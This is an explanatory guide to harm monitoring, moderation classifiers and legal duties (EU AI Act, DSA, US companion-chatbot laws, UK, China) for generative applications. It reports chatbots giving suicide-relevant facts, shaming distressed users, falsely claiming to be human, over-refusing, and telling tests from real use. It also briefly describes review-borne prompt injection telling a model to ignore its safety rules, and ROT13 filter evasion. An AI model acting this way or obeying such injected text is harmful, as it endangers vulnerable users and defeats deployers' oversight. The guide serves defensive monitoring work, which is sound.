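# Content moderation and responsible AI monitoring for generative applications: what deployers must watch besides accuracy

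## What can be wrong with an answer that is accurate?

A generative application is a product that uses an AI model to produce text, images, audio or video for its users, such as a shop chatbot, homework helper, companion app or photo editor. Usually one organisation, the provider, develops the AI model or system and supplies it to others, and another, the deployer, runs the application for users. (European Union law uses "deployer" in a narrower sense.) Many deployers already do quality monitoring, which means tracking whether live output is correct, relevant, grounded in its sources and useful. Harm monitoring means tracking whether live output is harmful, biased, unlawful or unsafe, whether or not it is correct.

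An invented case shows how an accurate answer can be unsafe. An online pharmacy adds a chat assistant to its website, built on a model rented from a provider. The assistant answers questions about the medicines on sale using the leaflets in their packets. A customer types that he wants to die, and in his next message he asks how much of a common painkiller is dangerous. The assistant retrieves the right leaflet, states the dose correctly and cites the leaflet as its source.

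The next morning, the pharmacy's quality dashboard shows no problem. The reply scores as correct because the dose matches the leaflet, as relevant because it answers the question, and as grounded because every claim has a source. But a pharmacist who had heard the same two sentences would not have told the man the dose. She would have asked him whether he was safe and tried to put him in touch with a crisis line, which the leaflet doesn't cover.

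Real chatbots have done much the same. Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) tested therapy chatbots in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health* and found that some gave a correct list of tall bridges to a user who had just lost a job and asked about them. In 2025, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, sorted questions about suicide by risk and put them to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. All three generally withheld the most dangerous material, such as specific how-to guidance, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune (2025). At the next level down, ChatGPT answered 78% of high-risk questions directly, Claude 69% and Gemini 20%, according to Live Science's *'Extremely alarming': ChatGPT and Gemini respond to high-risk questions about suicide*.

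Gemini's low figure came with over-refusal, which means declining or blocking an acceptable request. The primer *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) notes that Gemini was less likely to answer questions about suicide directly, whatever their risk.

A chatbot can also fail such a user without giving dangerous information. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (October 2026), a test with simulated users in distress, reports that when users disclosed suicidal thoughts, some chatbots shamed them or played the thoughts down. Many people are exposed to this risk. *VERA-MH* (2026), a safety evaluation for chatbots in mental health, cites OpenAI's figure of 1.2 million people a week who express suicidal intent or plans to ChatGPT.

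### Why a correctness score cannot register harm

A correctness score compares a reply with a reference answer that someone has approved in advance, so it depends only on the question, the reply and the reference answer. Suppose a mother types the same question to the pharmacy because her son has swallowed some tablets, and she gets the same reply. All three inputs are unchanged, so her reply must get the same score as the reply to the man who wants to die. Yet the reply that may send her to hospital in time may also help him end his life. Harm depends on who asks, why, and what follows, so no score computed from those three inputs alone can distinguish the two cases.

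The pharmacy could write a separate reference answer for customers who have said that they want to die, so that the assistant would score lower for a harmful reply. But someone would first have to decide which replies would be harmful and to whom, which is itself harm monitoring. This approach would also work only for situations that somebody had thought of.

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much the safety of an answer depends on who is asking. They collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to ordinary questions about health and money, such as whether to pay off debt or invest. People with professional experience in the two fields wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client had several problems at once, for instance debt, isolation and chronic illness.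 An LLM judge (a language model used to grade the output of an application) then scored the same answers twice for safety on a scale from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then for a client whose profile it was given. The score fell from 5, "safe", to 3, "somewhat unsafe", for highly vulnerable clients, but held steady or rose slightly for clients with low vulnerability.

The size of that drop is open to some doubt. Kempermann and colleagues did not validate the judge against human experts. Their instructions for the second grading also let the judge score a point lower for users with many constraints and a point higher for users with strong resources. The instructions may therefore account for part of the gap, though a one-point allowance does not by itself explain a two-point drop. The researchers are reassured that the same pattern appeared in all three models, but slanted instructions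 would slant all three models' scores in the same way.

Answers can still fall short when users supply the missing context themselves. In a second experiment, Kempermann and colleagues added up to five personal facts to each question, choosing either those that users said they would mention or those that professionals thought most relevant. Scores for the highly vulnerable clients rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the score for a generic user. The pharmacy's customer did disclose the most important fact, but in the message before his question, so a check that reads only the latest question and its reply would miss it.

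### Kinds of harm

Self-harm is one of several harms a deployer has to watch for. Some break only a company's own rules, while others break the law, which imposes its own duties on the deployer. The examples below are invented.

- Dangerous instructions. A household-products assistant correctly explains which two cleaners give off a poisonous gas when mixed, to a user who has been complaining about a neighbour.
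- Hate and harassment. A writing tool drafts a fluent, well-spelt message that mocks a colleague for her religion.
- Sexual content. A museum's guide app, asked for a love story about two painters, supplies an explicit scene to a visiting school group.
- Self-harm. The pharmacy assistant states the dangerous dose.
- Biased treatment. A letting agency's assistant describes every flat truthfully but offers fewer of them to applicants with foreign-sounding names. No single reply shows the fault, which appears only when someone compares many.
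- Private data. A delivery company's chatbot gives a caller another customer's home address. Here accuracy makes things worse, since a wrong address would have done less damage.
- Deception about being an AI. A companion app assures a lonely user that he is talking to a real woman in Leeds. This statement is false, so a correctness test could in principle catch it, but only if somebody had thought to include the question.
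- Unlawful images. A photo editor turns a holiday picture of a classmate into a nude.

Several of these replies contain no factual claim to check, and neither do some of the worst real ones. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* includes a conversation between a chatbot with a therapist persona and a simulated middle-aged man. When the man first discloses passive suicidal thoughts, the chatbot sneers at him for moping around the house and drinking instead of working. The evaluators marked the risk as "recognized", so the chatbot would have passed a simple test of whether it had detected the danger. They classified the case under shame and stigma.

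Nobody can say with much confidence how common each kind of harm is. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of AI for scams, fraud, blackmail and intimate images made without consent as well documented, but found little systematic data on how frequent or severe it is.

### Counting violations

A deployer has to decide which replies are harmful before it can count them. It does this in a content policy, the written rules for what an application may and may not produce. The pharmacy's policy might allow the assistant to answer the mother, but forbid it to state a dangerous dose to anyone who has expressed a wish to die and require it to offer a crisis line instead.

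People cannot read every reply, so deployers commonly use a moderation classifier, a model that scores or labels a text or image against the content policy. This classifier is part of the moderation layer, the set of checks around the main model that screen prompts and replies and decide what happens to them. Suppose the classifier gives each reply a score between 0 and 1. If the score is above a set threshold, the moderation layer acts, for instance by blocking the reply or alerting staff. The invented counts below are for 10,000 of the pharmacy's replies, which trained staff have also read and labelled.

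| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Violates the policy | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Acceptable | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 179 | 9,821 | 10,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all output that violates the policy, here 100 in 10,000, or 1%. The miss rate is the share of violating items that the classifier does not flag, here 20 in 100, or 20%. The false alarm rate is the share of acceptable items that it flags, here 99 in 9,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged items that violate the policy, here 80 in 179, or about 45%, so more than half of the alerts concern acceptable replies.

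The false alarm rate and precision are easy to confuse because both involve the same 99 replies, and a vendor can truthfully advertise a 1% false alarm rate for a classifier whose alerts are mostly wrong. If the pharmacy raises the threshold, it will get fewer false alarms but more misses. Without the staff's labels, it would know only the bottom row of the table.

### Monitoring in practice

Testing before release cannot replace monitoring live output. Bengio and colleagues report that this testing has become harder to do reliably because models more often distinguish a test from real use. A model update can also score well in testing and still do harm after release. Two reviews from 2026 describe what organisations do once a system is live.

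*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) was published in March as NIST AI 800-4 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. It draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops held in April and May 2025. One workshop had 33 attendees from federal agencies, another had 26 outside experts from universities, civil society and industry, and the largest had 157 people, including deployers, model hosts and independent evaluators. Two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme, and the work produced six categories of monitoring. Harmful output appears in four of these categories but does not have its own.

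| Category | What it asks of the system | Harmful output discussed under it |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does it still work as intended? | None |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | None |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to people, and of high quality? | Sycophancy (telling users what they already believe), sexually explicit storytelling |
| Security | Is it safe from attack and misuse? | Misuse of the system |
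| Compliance | Does it follow laws, standards and guidelines? | Breaches of terms of service, such as child sexual abuse material |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Harm that falls more heavily on some groups |

Rao and colleagues concede that the categories overlap, but the pharmacy's reply still doesn't fit neatly into any of them. The assistant worked as designed, nobody attacked it, and the customer was hardly misusing it in the sense a security team would mean. The reply probably fits best under human factors, where workshop attendees raised the problem of not knowing whether a system's users are children, elderly people or doctors, which one attendee said "changes the stakes". If a company gave each of the four categories to a different team, each team could easily end up handling some harmful output without any team being responsible for all of it.

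The workshops also suggest that some deployers are not checking for misuse. One attendee said of the use of adapted models to produce child sexual abuse material that "a lot of orgs are not monitoring for that". This is a single anonymous comment recorded by a note-taker, and it falls under compliance, one of the two categories that attendees and papers discussed least. Attendees also complained that they lacked agreed standards and were unsure what to measure. The literature search stopped at June 2025, so the evidence is somewhat dated.

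The second, more recent review, *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, November 2026), is about whether monitoring works. It covers 37 academic sources and 57 from grey literature, which includes preprints, company blogs, product websites and other material outside formal academic publishing. The review treats safety, fairness and the quality of generated text as separate properties to monitor, much as the distinction between harm and quality requires. Safety is among the properties the sources cover most often.

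Tests of these methods are much rarer. Of the 94 sources, 78 propose an approach or a tool. Naveed and colleagues found no formal evaluation in 45 of these, and offline or controlled tests in another 24. Only 9 evaluated monitoring in live production, where users change their habits and confirmation of an error may come late or never.

The evidence for generative AI is even thinner. Fifty sources dealt with it, and 46 of those were grey literature, including 33 websites for monitoring tools. This is partly because Naveed and colleagues excluded methods that had only benchmark results and no sign of practical use, so their count does not measure how much laboratory research exists on moderation classifiers. The count is still relevant to what a deployer can learn before buying a tool. Coralogix, one of the vendors in the review, advertises that more than 4,000 teams use its product, and Superwise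 advertises that it has monitored over 10 billion model outputs. Naveed and colleagues point out that such claims do not establish that a tool detects problems accurately.

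## What does the law require of a deployer?

Most of the legal duties on a company with a generative application concern what it tells people and what records it keeps. Few specify what an individual reply may contain. The duties vary with the country and the service's size and purpose. In the European Union, they also depend on the company's legal role, which may not be the one it expects.

### Provider, deployer or both

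The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, defines a deployer as a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), having authority means taking responsibility for the decision to deploy a system and for how it operates in practice. Authority does not require technical control. A provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark.

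The online pharmacy is a deployer because it chose to put the assistant on its website. It is almost certainly a provider as well, because it rented a model and turned it into a working assistant under its own name. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, likewise treats a company that offers a user-facing application built on someone else's model as the provider of the application, while the model's maker remains the provider of the model. A company that builds a chatbot in-house purely for its own use also becomes the chatbot's provider.

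If the pharmacy had licensed a finished chatbot and run it as supplied, it would be a deployer only. The line is harder to draw between these two cases. A company that retrains another provider's system on new data and releases it under its own name becomes the provider of a new system. But the Commission treats a customer as an ordinary user if it integrates a system "without the need for modifications or additional components". Many companies fall in between because they add their own documents and standing instructions to a bought chatbot but don't retrain it. These companies would be wise to keep a dated record of what they changed.

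From December 2027 at the earliest, stricter rules will apply to uses that the Act classes as high-risk. The summary in the European Commission's *Article 25* lists three ways to become the provider of such a system: rebranding it, modifying it substantially, or changing its purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider will then have to help the new one, for instance by sharing known limitations and failure modes, unless the original provider had clearly ruled out high-risk use.

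### Telling people that they are talking to an AI

Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, contains the duties that most generative applications will face first. The best-known one, telling people that they are dealing with an AI, falls on the provider, so a company that thinks of itself as only a deployer can easily overlook it.

Each person must be told, by the start of the first interaction, that they are dealing with AI. The European Commission does not accept a line in the terms and conditions, the bare word "assistant", or a general banner saying that services on the website use AI as sufficient notice. The Act makes an exception where the AI is obvious, but the Commission would confine it to cases with "almost no doubt left", and a chatbot on a consumer helpdesk does not qualify. A provider that relies on the exception must be able to justify it for its actual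 audience, including children and elderly people if they are likely to use the system.

One prominent notice is usually enough. The Commission considers reminders likely to be necessary in riskier settings, such as health advice, emotional distress and AI companions. The pharmacy's assistant gives health advice, so it probably needs them. The system must also disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks. The companion app that told a user he was talking to a real woman in Leeds would fail this requirement even if it had shown him a proper notice earlier.

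Article 50 does not prescribe a log for any of this. The obvious evidence is a record of which notice appeared in each session and when, but that would not reveal a reply like the one from the app in Leeds. To catch such replies, the provider would have to regularly ask the live system "are you human?" in every language and persona it offers, and count the wrong answers. It would also have to search real conversations for the same question.

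These details come from guidance, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. When the Commission approved the text on 20 July 2026, it noted in *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) that the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption, once every translation was ready. The translations are now on the official page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). The duties come from the Act and do not depend on the guidelines' adoption.

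### Marking and labelling what the system makes

Article 50 also divides the duties for generated content between the provider and the deployer. The provider must mark synthetic text, images, audio and video with machine-readable, detectable marks. The deployer must add a label that people can see, but only to deepfakes and some published text.

Under the amending law reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), providers of systems already on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to start marking outputs. A company that buys its system from a vendor will want to check that the marks work. *Show your work* (2026), the law firm DLA Piper's account of the guidelines, suggests asking the vendor which outputs carry marks, how anyone can detect them, and whether they survive ordinary handling in the customer's environment. The useful measurement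 is therefore the share of outputs whose mark a detector still finds after the usual cropping, compression or copying, since counting marks at creation would overstate how many remain detectable.

A deepfake, for this purpose, is content that would falsely appear authentic and that resembles people, places, objects or events that exist or plausibly could. DLA Piper gives two examples from the guidelines. An AI-made video of a synthetic chief executive congratulating the staff is a deepfake, but a picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower is not, because the scene defies the laws of physics. Works that are obviously artistic or satirical need only a discreet label, such as a line in the credits.

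The rule on text covers AI-written material published to inform the public on matters of public interest. It doesn't cover the pharmacy's chat replies, since each goes to one customer. It would cover an article on the pharmacy's website comparing diets for people with a particular disease; the European Commission's guidelines give a very similar example of covered text. The pharmacy could leave the label off if a competent person had reviewed the article and someone held editorial responsibility for it. The review must at least check the facts, so a spell-check doesn't count, and neither does a review by a second AI system. The exception lapses if an AI rewrites the text after the editor has approved it. To rely on the exception, the pharmacy would need to keep the reviewer's name, the approved version and a record of any later change.

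Deployers must also tell people when a system uses biometric data, such as a face or voice, to infer their emotions or sort them into categories, though this duty applies to fewer applications. DLA Piper describes a hypothetical financial firm whose lifelike avatar advises customers, infers their stress from their expressions and tone, and writes market commentary that is published without review. That product could trigger every duty in Article 50, some for the vendor and some for the firm.

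Companies can show how they meet the marking and labelling duties by signing a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in June 2026. The code does not cover the chatbot notice. About 190 organisations had signed by the time the duties took effect, according to McCann FitzGerald's *AI Transparency*, another law firm's briefing. Signing gives a company an accepted way to demonstrate compliance and may reduce a fine, but it is not proof that the company complies. Companies that do not sign should compare their own measures with the code's and can expect more requests for information.

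The maximum fine for breaching Article 50 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower amount applies, so a pharmacy with an annual turnover of €10 million would risk at most €300,000. National authorities enforce the rules against most applications. The AI Office, part of the Commission, handles applications whose provider also made the underlying model. In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the Commission concedes that effective enforcement depends on whether member states properly designate their authorities and give them enough resources.

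None of these requirements would have helped the man who asked about painkillers, because the pharmacy could tell him he was talking to an AI, mark every reply as AI-generated, and still tell him the dose. The European Commission says that complying with Article 50 does not indicate that a system or its output is lawful.

### Monitoring and logging high-risk systems

The AI Act requires deployers to monitor only high-risk systems. These include AI used in recruitment, exam marking and credit scoring, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. A chatbot that interviews and ranks job applicants would be high-risk, but an assistant that uses medicine leaflets to answer questions probably would not.

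The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the deployer's duties in full. An employer using the interview bot would have to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to competent, trained people with the authority to act. It would have to monitor the system and, if it suspected a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, stop using the system and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. It would have to immediately report any serious incident, such as a death or serious harm to someone's health. It would also have to tell applicants about the system and workers about any such system used on them.

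The Act's clearest logging rule requires deployers to keep the system's automatically generated logs, as far as they control them, for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Data protection law may well do so, since chatbot logs can contain intimate disclosures, which a company cannot keep indefinitely just because they might be useful in an investigation.

Logs alone would not show that a person was overseeing the system. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, warns that many companies would offer an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. Better evidence would show who the reviewer is, what that person may decide, what triggers an intervention, where problems are escalated and what happened when the system went wrong. Many mid-sized companies also have a retention policy but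 can't show that it covers the AI system, or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

Deployers do not have to do any of this yet. The Digital Omnibus, the amending law of July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already in service by those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030. A private employer could install the interview bot before December 2027, leave its design unchanged and never come under Article 26.

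The AI Act requires deployers to report serious incidents only for high-risk systems. If the pharmacy's customer had died after reading the reply, the Act would not have required the pharmacy to report the death.

### Assessing the risks of a very large service

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online intermediaries such as platforms and search engines, comes much closer to requiring harm monitoring. Its heaviest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", making it the first generative AI service under these rules. OpenAI had reported about 159 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search function alone, according to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according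 to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*.

OpenAI will have to assess the systemic risks of the service and its algorithms every year, and then reduce them. Article 34 of the DSA lists the risks: the spread of illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to public debate, elections and public security; and harm related to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being. The last group plainly covers replies to users who talk of suicide. OpenAI must keep the documents behind each assessment for at least three years. It must also submit to independent audits, give access to data and publish transparency reports.

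It is less clear how much of ChatGPT this covers. Many conversations never use the web, and the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service". Tech Policy Press' *What ChatGPT's DSA designation means for OpenAI and the EU* notes that the designation does not appear to separate search from the rest. The scope matters because a user in crisis is likely to be chatting, not searching, so an assessment limited to search could leave out the conversations that most need assessing.

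Nearly all other generative applications are too small for these duties to apply. Many also fall outside the DSA, which regulates services that carry, store or help people find information from others. A shop's chatbot that writes its own answers about the shop's goods does not obviously do any of these. The size threshold makes sense for election risks, which grow with the audience, but less sense for self-harm, since a single conversation can be enough to cause it.

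### Responding to users in crisis

Several American states have more direct rules for companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing relationship with the user. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's SB 243 in January 2026. Washington and Oregon passed laws in 2026 that take effect on 1 January 2027. All four laws require a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including a referral to a crisis service.

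| | Notice that it is an AI | Public record | Who can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | At the start, then every three hours | None | Attorney general; up to $15,000 a day |
| California | If a reasonable person would be misled; known minors also get reminders every three hours | Protocol online; annual report to the state from July 2027 | Injured users; actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
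| Washington | At the start, then every three hours, or every hour for minors | Protocol online, with the year's number of crisis referrals | Attorney general and injured users, under consumer protection law |
| Oregon | If a reasonable person would be misled | Annual report to the state health authority | Injured users; damages of at least $1,000 per violation |

New York's law covers a system that remembers earlier sessions, asks unprompted questions about emotions and keeps up a dialogue on personal matters. California's covers any system with human-like responses that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions. A general-purpose assistant could meet the Californian test even if nobody designed it as a companion. Both states exclude chatbots that a business uses only for customer service, so neither law would apply to the pharmacy, even though its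 customer disclosed the kind of thing the protocols are meant to address.

The report required by California's SB 243 must give the number of crisis referrals in the previous year, without identifying users, and describe the operator's protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts. The operator must use evidence-based methods to measure such thoughts. The referral count is one of the few harm-related counts that the law requires of a company, but it includes only what the system detected. In the pharmacy's invented table, the equivalent figure would be the 179 flagged replies, which include 99 false alarms and omit the 20 violations the classifier missed. An operator would report zero referrals whether its chatbot missed every crisis or its users never had one. To distinguish these cases, a regulator would need an estimate of missed crises, which SB 243 does not explicitly require.

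The right to sue gives companies another reason to keep records. A user who sues in California must show that a violation caused an injury. The operator will then want to show which protocol was running that day, whether the system detected the disclosure, and what the user saw next.

### Preventing and removing illegal content

The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act requires services within its scope to assess the risks of illegal content and harm to children, take proportionate measures and keep written records of what they did. Fines can reach £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. But Parliament wrote the Act with social media and search engines in mind, and the Act covers chatbots only when they resemble one of these or can produce pornography.

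Ofcom, the regulator, explained in an open letter in November 2024 which generative tools the Act covers. The Act applies to sites where users can share chatbots they have made or content a chatbot has produced, and to generative tools that search several websites or databases. It also requires age checks for tools that can generate pornographic material. It does not cover a chatbot that talks to one user at a time and has none of these features. The pharmacy's assistant would therefore fall outside the Act, because it searches only the pharmacy's own leaflets. A private conversation with a companion app may fall outside it too. The British government announced in February 2026 that it would extend the duties on illegal content to all chatbots, so a deployer in the UK should check how far that change has come into force.

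China regulates the output itself and holds a chatbot's operator directly responsible for it. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public, including those built on another company's model. A company that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, take corrective steps such as retraining the model, and report it to the authorities. Under labelling rules that took effect in September 2025, a service may provide content without a visible label if a user requests it, but must then keep the relevant logs for at least six months. "Illegal content" in China includes a good deal of political speech, so these rules are a poor model for anyone who wants only to prevent harm to users.

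### Answering for what a chatbot tells a customer

Older law also applies to chatbots. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided who was responsible for a chatbot's mistake. Jake Moffatt visited the airline's website after a grandmother's death, and its chatbot said that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied. Air Canada refused because its actual policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, ruled out claims after travel.

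Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from the chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument remarkable. It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, and that customers did not have to check one part of it against another. The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

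The decision does not bind other courts, and the sum was small. It also concerned a false statement, which quality monitoring could have caught. The pharmacy's reply was true, so a misrepresentation claim would fail, and the man's family would have to make the harder case that the pharmacy was careless to give that answer to a person in his state. Moffatt did have a screenshot of the conversation, however, and if a company keeps no logs, the customer may hold the only record.

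### What the law leaves to the deployer

None of the American, British or EU laws described here requires every deployer to screen every prompt and reply. The DSA forbids governments from imposing a general monitoring duty on online intermediaries. That rule protects companies that carry other people's information, and it's doubtful how far it protects a company whose own model writes the text. The EU's new ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent comes closest to a screening duty, because some providers can avoid the ban only by having adequate safeguards.

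These laws also don't set a maximum miss rate for a moderation classifier or require a deployer to measure prevalence. A company can show that it has a crisis protocol even if the protocol fails half the time. The duty to train staff is similarly weak. The AI Act used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had sufficient knowledge of AI. Since the Digital Omnibus, they need only take measures to support that knowledge, and staff don't have to reach any particular level.

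EU legislators made that change because they thought the duties were too heavy. In the recitals to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the formal name of the Digital Omnibus, they explain that technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. The old training duty was especially burdensome for small companies. The point about standards is fair, because a company can't easily show that its monitoring is adequate when nobody has defined "adequate". It supports waiting until the standards exist, but it doesn't explain why systems installed in the meantime should stay exempt permanently.

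More than a hundred civil society organisations opposed the wider package that included the Digital Omnibus, calling it a rollback of fundamental rights. They have a strong case on timing for high-risk AI, because employers and lenders already use these systems, and until December 2027 the people they assess will lack the monitoring, logs and incident reports that the Act provides for.

The same dispute was sharper in California, where the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media withdrew its support for SB 243 after amendments weakened it, and backed a rival bill, AB 1064. That bill would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, saying that such broad restrictions might amount to a total ban on children's use of these products. He had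 reason to worry, since no developer can promise that a language model will never produce a harmful reply. SB 243 avoids this problem by requiring a protocol instead of a result, so a company can comply without knowing how often its protocol fails.

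## How does a moderation layer work, from prompt to reply?

Because the law seldom specifies what a reply may contain, the deployer must decide this itself and build checks to enforce the decision. An invented household goods retailer, for example, has a chat assistant on its website, built on a model rented from a provider. A customer asks whether she can use bleach on top of the limescale remover already in her shower. The right answer is no, because the two can give off poisonous chlorine gas. Another customer, who has been complaining about his neighbour for ten minutes, asks which two products make the most gas. Almost the same facts would answer both questions, so a moderation layer that blocked all talk of chlorine gas would also withhold the warning from the first customer.

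### Turning a content policy into rules

The retailer's staff might manage with a policy that reads "no dangerous advice about cleaning products". A machine would apply it erratically, because it doesn't define "dangerous" or explain what to do with a warning. A usable version might look like this:

Rule C2 covers mixing cleaning products. The moderation layer labels the assistant's latest reply 0 (safe), 1 (careless), 2 (severe) or "unclear", taking the whole conversation into account, and returns the label, the rule number and a one-sentence reason. A dangerous mixture is any combination of products that gives off toxic gas, catches fire or explodes. A reply is labelled 0 if it warns against a dangerous mixture, 1 if it recommends one or fails to warn a customer who proposes one, and 2 if it explains how to produce more gas or names a dangerous mixture to someone who has threatened to hurt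 others. First aid is always 0. If two labels fit, the higher one applies, but if the customer mentions suicide, rule S1 replaces C2. For example, a reply that names two products nobody should combine gets 0, or 2 if the customer has threatened a neighbour. A reply that describes in general terms how a character in a novel might gas a room is "unclear".

The layout follows OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), written for a model that reads and applies a deployer's policy. The guide recommends including an instruction, definitions, criteria that separate violations from acceptable content, and short examples of both. It advises against words such as "generally" and "usually", and recommends stating which rule takes priority when two conflict and when a person should decide. Early testing suggested that policies work best at 400 to 600 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the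 retailer can add a few more examples.

Severity levels let one rule lead to several actions. The guide's example, a spam policy, has levels ranging from clumsy formatting to phishing. It also labels what a text contains separately from what the user is asking for. The retailer needs both labels, because the angry customer's question is worrying even if the assistant reveals nothing harmful. But the retailer shouldn't copy the spam policy's instruction to lower the severity of unclear items by one level. That makes sense when the worst outcome is an unwanted advertisement, but here a neighbour could be poisoned.

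### Following one question through the system

The application sends the customer's message to a prompt check before the main model receives it. Earlier messages should go with it, as *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) recommends in its proposed minimum standard, because a user can spread harmful intent over several turns. The question about the shower should pass, because if the check blocked it, the main model could not warn the customer.

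Filters do make this kind of mistake. The developer dw-eastwind (2026) reported in *Azure OpenAI API* that Microsoft's filter rejected a routine product search during their test of a quotation system for industrial safety equipment. When the filter rejects a prompt, the service returns an error instead of a reply, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. The retailer's code then has to turn the error into a message a customer can understand.

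Next, the assistant retrieves the two product pages, which include customer reviews. Anyone can write a review, and one might contain an instruction telling the model, for example, to ignore its safety rules. Microsoft calls this an indirect attack and offers a classifier for it, which requires the developer to mark where the documents are in the prompt. But a review that claims the two products are safe to use together contains no instruction for this classifier to detect. The retailer could avoid the problem by answering safety questions only from the manufacturers' safety sheets.

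The main model then drafts an answer. Its provider has taught it to decline harmful requests, commonly by training it on people's ratings of replies. This training stops many harmful requests without any work by the retailer, but it reflects the provider's idea of harm, and determined users can get round it. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that attackers who had ten tries could still get past models' safeguards about half the time. The retailer can add its own standing instructions, such as to warn about dangerous mixtures, but the model may not always follow them.

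The draft tells the customer not to combine the products, and to rinse the shower and open a window. A reply check compares the draft with rule C2 and should return 0. A cruder check might flag it because it mentions poisonous gas. OpenAI warns that its moderation model can flag even a refusal that discusses harmful content, and advises developers to treat scores as signals rather than automatic decisions to block.

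The retailer's code combines the results and chooses an action:

- Allow. The customer sees the draft unchanged.
- Block. The customer sees a standard message instead. The angry customer might get a short refusal.
- Rewrite. The system asks the model for a new draft with rule C2 attached. This suits a careless reply, but the new draft needs a check of its own.
- Add help. The reply stays, and the application adds the number of a poisons helpline.
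- Warn. The application tells the customer that the request breaks its rules, and may suspend the account if he persists.
- Send to a person. A member of staff reads the conversation and decides. A customer with fumes in the bathroom can't wait for that, so the application should show a standard warning in the meantime.

A purchased filter may offer fewer choices. Microsoft lets a deployer either annotate flagged text, which attaches the result and lets the text through, or annotate and block it. The retailer would have to program the other actions itself.

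Finally, the system writes a log entry. It should record which checks ran, the version of each checker and of the policy, the scores, the rule number, the action and how much of the reply the customer saw. Versions matter because OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service and warns that policies based on its scores may need recalibration. Without version numbers, the retailer could mistake a change in the checker for a change in its customers. The entry for a blocked reply should also include the draft, because without it nobody can later judge whether the block was right.

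### Kinds of checker

| Checker | What it reads | What it returns | Running cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | Text | Match or no match | Almost none | Ignores context |
| Classifier with fixed categories | Text, sometimes images | Categories, often with scores | Low to moderate | Never sees the deployer's policy |
| Model that reads a policy | The policy and the text | A label and a reason | High | Slow |
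| Probe | The main model's internal activations | A score | Very low | Needs access to the model's internals |

A word list is a poor way to moderate a household-goods assistant. A filter for the word "bleach" would flag a large share of innocent questions and miss misspellings. People can also evade a list by encoding their text, for example in ROT13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet. According to OpenAI, fixed rules of this kind work well for clear-cut cases but poorly for satire, coded language and fine distinctions.

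A classifier with fixed categories handles varied wording better. Its developers collect thousands of examples, label them according to a policy, and train the classifier to reproduce the labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the classifier learns the policy only indirectly, from the labeled examples. Any change to the policy therefore requires retraining.

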